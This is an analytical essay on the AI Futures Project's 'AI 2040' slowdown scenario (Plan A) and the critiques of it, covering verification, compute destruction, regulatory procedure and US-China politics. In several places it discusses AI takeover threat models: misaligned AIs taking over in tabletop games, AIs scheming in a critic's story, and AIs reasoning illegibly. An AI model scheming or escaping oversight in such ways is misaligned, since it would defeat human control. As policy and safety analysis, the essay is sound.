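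A future study could reduce this problem by asking participants to imagine that governments choose their strategy by drawing lots. The choice would then be unrelated to how frightened or cooperative the governments already were, so any difference between the forecasts would have to come from the strategy. Participants could estimate how likely a given treaty is to last ten years, how much safety research would get done in that time, and how likely war would be under each plan. The disagreement between *AI 2040* and supporters of a halt would be a good subject for such a study, because it depends largely on estimates like these.

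## A written plan attacked in public: AI 2040 and its critics

The AI Futures Project tested its own strategy by writing it out in detail and inviting people to attack it. *AI 2040*, which came out in early July 2026, follows a verified slowdown year by year. The plan was specific enough for critics to find particular faults, and they helped change one author's mind on an important point, even though they had no teams, agreed rules or decision-maker to report to.

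### Scenario scrutiny

The method comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project. The essay recommends that anyone with a proposal try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. While writing, they should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Actors sometimes fail to follow their incentives, for example out of ignorance, but the writer has to explain why.

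The essay lists six faults that this can expose.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| An appeal to values with no content | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI, with no account of who would build or control it |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers as in earlier waves of automation, although AGI could do the new jobs too |
| A goal nobody has thought through | Beating China to AGI |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | A treaty whose members never look for a way out |
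| Inconsistency | A pause that needs inspection technology nobody has built |
| Missing the main problem | Legal liability, when a company two months ahead of China must decide whether to switch off an AI it can't trust |

The essay borrows a question about beating China from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. If the United States reaches AGI first, and China starts an emergency programme that will catch up in a year, what does the United States do with that year? It could sabotage Chinese projects, ask the United Nations to ban them, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern doubts that people who want to win the race have chosen any of these. Eisenhower asked the Solarium teams much the same question about winning a global war.

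The method's inventors also found a mistake in their own draft of *AI 2040* by using it. In the draft, the United States and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could program better than the best engineers. The inventors then noticed that a solid agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they changed their view of what governments should do now. A plain list of what a treaty requires might have exposed the same gap, but writing the story also gave them a deadline for developing the technology.

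AI 2040 acknowledges that scenarios have drawbacks. A story follows a single path and doesn't show which details its author is sure of, so critics can waste time on trivia. Busy officials may not read it. Writers can become more confident without resolving the parts they treated superficially, and people tend to overrate the likelihood of anything they can easily picture. AI 2040 therefore calls for outside reviewers and for policies that would also work in other futures. It compares a scenario to the blueprint in a builder's bid, which is necessary but not sufficient to win the contract.

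One reader of the essay objected to the equilibrium question because some leaders act on ego or whim. The warning is fair, but a writer can account for a president's temper as easily as the president's interests.

### Plan A and the rivals its authors wrote for it

*AI 2040* has six authors, listed in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It recommends a strategy called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and stop frontier development for about six months while they set up inspections. The two countries then resume progress at a cautious pace, pause again in the 2030s when AI matches the top human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030.

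Kokotajlo gave the plan's four principles in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to forbid an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and improves itself ever faster. The second is "total research transparency", under which companies publish how they train their models. The third is to let rival companies and countries catch up, which this transparency makes possible. The fourth is to keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since signing it.

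The scenario reaches a point where a new American president has to choose among five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Main drawback, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| A: the deal | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | Regulators may approve a dangerous AI by mistake |
| B: fight China | Spends its lead on safety and sabotages Chinese AI to lengthen it | The conflict may escalate |
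| C: burn the lead | Adds safeguards that cost no more than a few months | A few months are too short to solve alignment |
| D: default | Lets companies race at full speed | AIs take over their own development with little supervision |
| S: shut it all down | Halts frontier AI | The agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for |

The same team wrote and judged all five plans. In its short stories for plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the United States refuses to let China check its compliance. A real advocate of racing might have written a story in which Washington builds a commanding lead and then offers inspections. The plan for a halt got little better treatment. Kokotajlo acknowledged, in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, that he had written the alternatives in less detail and without definite endings. Plan A took up most of the team's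 time for a year. In Project Solarium, every team had the same six weeks and someone to defend its strategy.

Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they would benefit. This assumption also makes it easier for the plan to succeed in the story. It is defensible, because a recommendation has to be addressed to somebody. But it exempts the American government from the equilibrium question, and several of the best objections concern what that government would really do.

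The authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 per cent. He defends the plan as better than the alternatives.

An earlier ranking by Greenblatt (2025) seems to support him. It compares five plans, A to E, by how much time and effort the world devotes to safety. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. Under B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years, and under C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months. Under D, a small team inside a company works on safety with little support from its employer, and under E, almost nobody does. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover rises from 7 per cent under A to 75 per cent under E.

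Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040*, so the two rankings are not independent. The figures also can't isolate a plan's own effect, because a world able to cooperate for ten years would already be taking the danger seriously, and would be safer than one in which a handful of employees are on their own. The forecasts about an international pause in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had the same weakness.

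### What happens if the deal fails

Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, quantifies his objection to the plan. From about 2030, the deal holds back better algorithms, but companies keep building data centres. If the deal failed, somebody could use the extra computing power to run AIs that improve themselves. Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates, then builds huge structures out of dry wood to study it.

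The calculation is short. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, which makes it roughly 100 times larger. It grows by another factor of about 100 by 2040. Davidson takes from the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster:

- A deal that fails in 2033, after 100-fold growth: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster
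- A deal that fails in 2040, after 10,000-fold growth: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, or about 600 times faster

An explosion that would have lasted a year without the deal would then last two weeks, or less than a day.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the launch, gives a slightly different estimate. It estimates that cutting computing power tenfold would make the explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. Small differences in this figure can change the result a great deal, because the calculation multiplies it by itself up to four times.

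A commenter on a forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raised a different difficulty, which is that some steps in research take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to produce a result, more chips won't speed it up. The last column below adds an invented assumption that 5 per cent of the original year is waiting that nobody can shorten.

| Growth in computing power | Davidson's figure | The project's figure, with its range | Davidson's figure with 5% fixed waiting |
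|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 25 times faster: about 2 weeks | 36 times (12 to 64): about 10 days | 11 times: about a month |
| 10,000-fold | 625 times: about 14 hours | 1,296 times (150 to 4,096): about 7 hours | 19 times: about 19 days |

Including even a little fixed waiting time removes the most alarming numbers. Davidson's conclusion still mostly holds, because 19 days is very little time for governments to notice a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

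How much this objection counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous a reader already thinks AI is. Davidson points out that someone who thinks an ordinary intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone loses little if it goes faster. But if the real risk is 10 per cent, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, Plan A could create the disaster it is meant to prevent. Sceptics and worried readers might therefore disagree about this objection for the same reason they disagree about AI risk in general.

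### The threat to destroy data centres

Davidson had raised this problem when he read a draft. AI 2040 responds with a proposal related to deterrence by sabotage, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the chips in them would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permission. China would build in Canada on the same terms. If either side cheated, the other would cut off permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

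Davidson doubts that the victim could detect cheating within days, or destroy the cheating country's data centres before that country had copied its AI elsewhere and sent troops to defend them. He worries most that the victim would choose not to try. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it discourages enforcement, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own.

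China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China has 20 per cent. Both also keep some older chips in storage, beyond the other's reach, and the United States has 80 per cent of those to China's 8 per cent. If China carried out the threat, its computing power would fall from more than half that of the United States to a tenth. To stop the cheat from quickly rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by the late 2030s would make up most of the physical economy.

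The blogger 1a3orn also objected that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas the only sign of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts who disagree but conclude that one has perhaps begun. A government could use the threat for unrelated reasons, too. For example, if China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by wrecking both countries' data centres.

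Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb a country's data centres without human approval if it broke the treaty. That would deal with hesitation, but governments would have to trust AIs with an act of war during a programme whose purpose is to find out whether AIs can be trusted.

Davidson's other proposal, which is more attractive, is for governments to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. Such AI might be harder to check, because small models under pressure to perform may stop reasoning in readable words, and secret projects can get hold of leaked algorithms more easily than data centres. But a government that limits hardware first can add data centres later, whereas it would be very reluctant to demolish ones it had already built. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he leans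 towards limiting hardware first because that keeps both options open.

The AI Futures Project agrees that somebody should work out a version of Plan A that mainly limits computing power, and says it would be easier to enforce. But its own tabletop exercises give a reason for caution. In a recent game, players severely restricted computing power without requiring research transparency. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that something like this had happened roughly twice in about ten games based on Plan A. Because the players both capped computing power and dropped transparency, the games don't show which change caused the bad outcomes.

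Games based on Plan A otherwise ended better than the project's usual ones. But the Plan A games began with an informal understanding between Washington and Beijing already in place, so they could not test whether the two governments would reach one.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

1a3orn's main complaint is that Plan A has elaborate rules for watching and destroying computing power but no procedure for deciding what companies may do with it. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns while doing its job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi gives way in return for an American ban. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid this sort of bargaining.

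Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He wrote that even the loose version improves on the present, and that he would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The first half of the answer is reasonable, but it doesn't address 1a3orn's point that the gap would stop governments from signing. The treaty drafted at MIRI at least has an executive council and numerical limits on training, so the supporters of a halt have worked out this part in more detail.

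Another critic, in the discussion of the launch post, used the project's own method against it by writing a story. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Academics begin to suspect that the model has also become smarter, and they email the American AI safety institute, which has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about an ocean data centre that is harming fish. By the time the institute has talked to the Indian regulator, European and American companies have copied the technique. Signs that the AIs are scheming then gradually increase, but the president is busy with a war and a conference about the fish when the institute asks him to intervene.

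The critic concludes that regulating algorithms would slow progress by at most a factor of two, and that governments are better at controlling physical things such as chips and factories. The story is joking in places and doesn't prove that estimate, but it follows the consequences further than *AI 2040* does at this point. It also describes the failure that Kokotajlo himself considers most likely, regulators approving something dangerous.

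1a3orn also expects China to see no need for a deal. American AI was perhaps eight months ahead when the essay appeared, but China led in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that eight months will decide its future. Kokotajlo conceded that this would undermine the case for China signing, but replied that a United States at risk of falling behind would want the deal more. Davidson fears that Plan A brings China too close to the United States, while one commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thought China would accept equality but never a treaty that preserved an American lead. If both are right about their own side, there are no terms both countries would accept, and a more detailed inspection plan would not change that.

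The dispute over privacy produced a more useful answer. Inspectors would have physical access to the traffic of most AI systems, in a world where people use AI for nearly everything. By 1a3orn's account, the plan allows services that promise not to store users' data to run on the equivalent of 100,000 top-end chips. Services with weaker protection could use another 100 million, and services with none could use 100 billion. If companies filled all three allowances, about a millionth of the world's AI would be fully private. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D. He also conceded that Plan A would still work tolerably with changes to two of its most unpopular rules. It could allow a much larger private share and drop its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to download.

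A commenter went further, arguing that any plan that protects the public from governments has a similar version without the protection, and that the governments carrying out the plan would prefer that version. Kokotajlo agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but thought a group of governments watching each other would be much better than a single dictator. He also admitted that a halt might be better still.

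### Forecast, recommendation and domestic politics

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had helped the authors improve the scenario as they wrote it. His first objection was that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they merely expect. For instance, the scenario hands the world over to AIs in 2040, but Mowshowitz reports that the authors would prefer a slower handover. This supports Ngo's objection, since readers could easily take the date in the title as the one the authors want.

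The authors had published a supplement to separate their assumptions from their recommendations, but Kokotajlo has said they could have been clearer. His example is a dividend that the American government pays from the profits of AI. AI 2040 recommends including foreigners in the dividend. It describes them getting less than Americans because the authors expect that to happen, although they would like the shares to be equal in the long run. A critic who attacks the unequal shares is therefore attacking a forecast, whereas the dividend itself is part of the plan.

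Ngo also thinks *AI 2040* pays too much attention to the race with China. He expects AI to cause trouble inside both the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans fear that companies will use AI to censor them, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and the Chinese Communist Party fears anything that loosens its control. Leaders might therefore slow AI development for domestic reasons, and a treaty would last longer if it rested on laws that each country already had. Larsen answered that people in Washington already think in terms of a race, so a plan has to start from that view. Mowshowitz agreed, and quoted another critic who thought the scenario underestimated American hostility to China.

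Kokotajlo changed his mind on this question. By late July he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He called this more plausible and a better strategy. Beijing would take an American offer more seriously if the United States had already restricted its own companies. The benefits would also start sooner. Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins in 2029. Slowing down first would help China catch up, but he thinks only a little, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

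This is better evidence of influence than most exercises produce. The original plan was published, a statement a few weeks later gave reasons for the change, and the change went in the direction Ngo had urged. But Kokotajlo credited "feedback from a variety of people", so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Ngo. AI 2040 had also included a domestic-first version among its alternatives from the start, so its authors switched to an option they already knew.

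Ngo's third objection, that AI 2040 predicts too sudden a rise in AI's power, changed less. He points out that test scores have risen far faster than AI's effects on the world, and he expects a gradual shift over 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo relies on other trends, such as the length of programming tasks that an AI can finish alone and AI companies' revenue growth. Mowshowitz thinks the plan would survive much slower economic change, but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

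### An argument that went nowhere

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections to Plan A, and the team answered each in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Krier dislikes grand plans and would rather let societies muddle through by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks that Plan A gives governments tools of repression and barely considers how they might abuse them. The team replied that ten years leave far more room for trial and error than a few months, and that the American government can already inspect data centres and block the release of models.

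A commenter noted that a president who uses such powers today loses political capital and may lose in court. Under Plan A, using them would be routine. The team also did not answer some of Krier's practical questions, including what would happen to Taiwan.

Much of the exchange was about who had misrepresented whom. The team opened with a list of "false representations". One reader counted 16 quotations from Krier in it and thought several were ordinary disagreements. For example, Krier had described the plan as de facto nationalisation. The team treated this as an error because the companies stay private, but someone who thinks heavy regulation amounts to nationalisation has not misread the plan. Another reader came away more sympathetic to Krier. Krier had said in advance that he wouldn't continue the discussion.

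The underlying disagreement was testable. Krier does not believe that the American economy will grow by 50 per cent in 2032, because companies take years to put new technology to use. A member of the team suspected that Krier doesn't expect AI to become that capable. Readers objected that people can expect superintelligence and still doubt the economics or dislike the policies. Kahneman's rules for adversarial collaboration would have required the two sides to settle whether they disagreed about AI's capabilities, the economics or the policies, and to say what evidence would change their minds, but neither side was obliged to follow those rules here.

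Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, proposed something close to this. He would support a plan like *AI 2040* if he were confident that superintelligence was coming by 2030, and would side with its critics if he were confident that it wasn't. Being unsure, he suggests that both camps agree on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a super-pandemic. If enough of them occurred within a set time, everybody would become much more open to a slowdown. Each camp could accept the agreement because it expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to it, because people have passed many earlier red lines for AI with little thought.

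### The plans nobody has written

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that praises the plan but considers human conduct its weakest link, reports that the AI Futures Project asked critics to compare Plan A with real alternatives instead of a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". The request is fair but hard to meet while the alternatives are so sketchy. The AI Futures Project says nobody has publicly worked through another plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth. It would like to see competing scenarios for an indefinite halt, a domestic-first slowdown, an agreement to limit stocks of AI chips, and a "CERN for AI", and is considering prizes for useful follow-up work.

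Defensive acceleration is in a similar position. Plan A budgets $100 trillion by the mid-2030s for defence against biological, cyber and other threats, but nobody has worked out how to spend it. Buterin lists worthwhile technologies but doesn't give a year-by-year account of how they would arrive in time.

A halt is the rival strategy that most needs its own writing team, because the team behind Plan A takes it seriously. Nate Soares of MIRI calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks people and AIs working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes that attempting the plan would instead produce enough evidence of danger to persuade leaders to stop.

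The critic who wrote about the Indian company also described a halt that would be harder to break. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that anyone who broke the agreement would need 10 or 20 years to rebuild. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried about a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips. Such a project would hardly matter in a world full of data centres, but after a halt it might slowly improve its algorithms until it could automate AI research with no competitors. He said his team had a model of such cases, but he didn't think the answer was obvious either way. The critic replied that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would bomb it.
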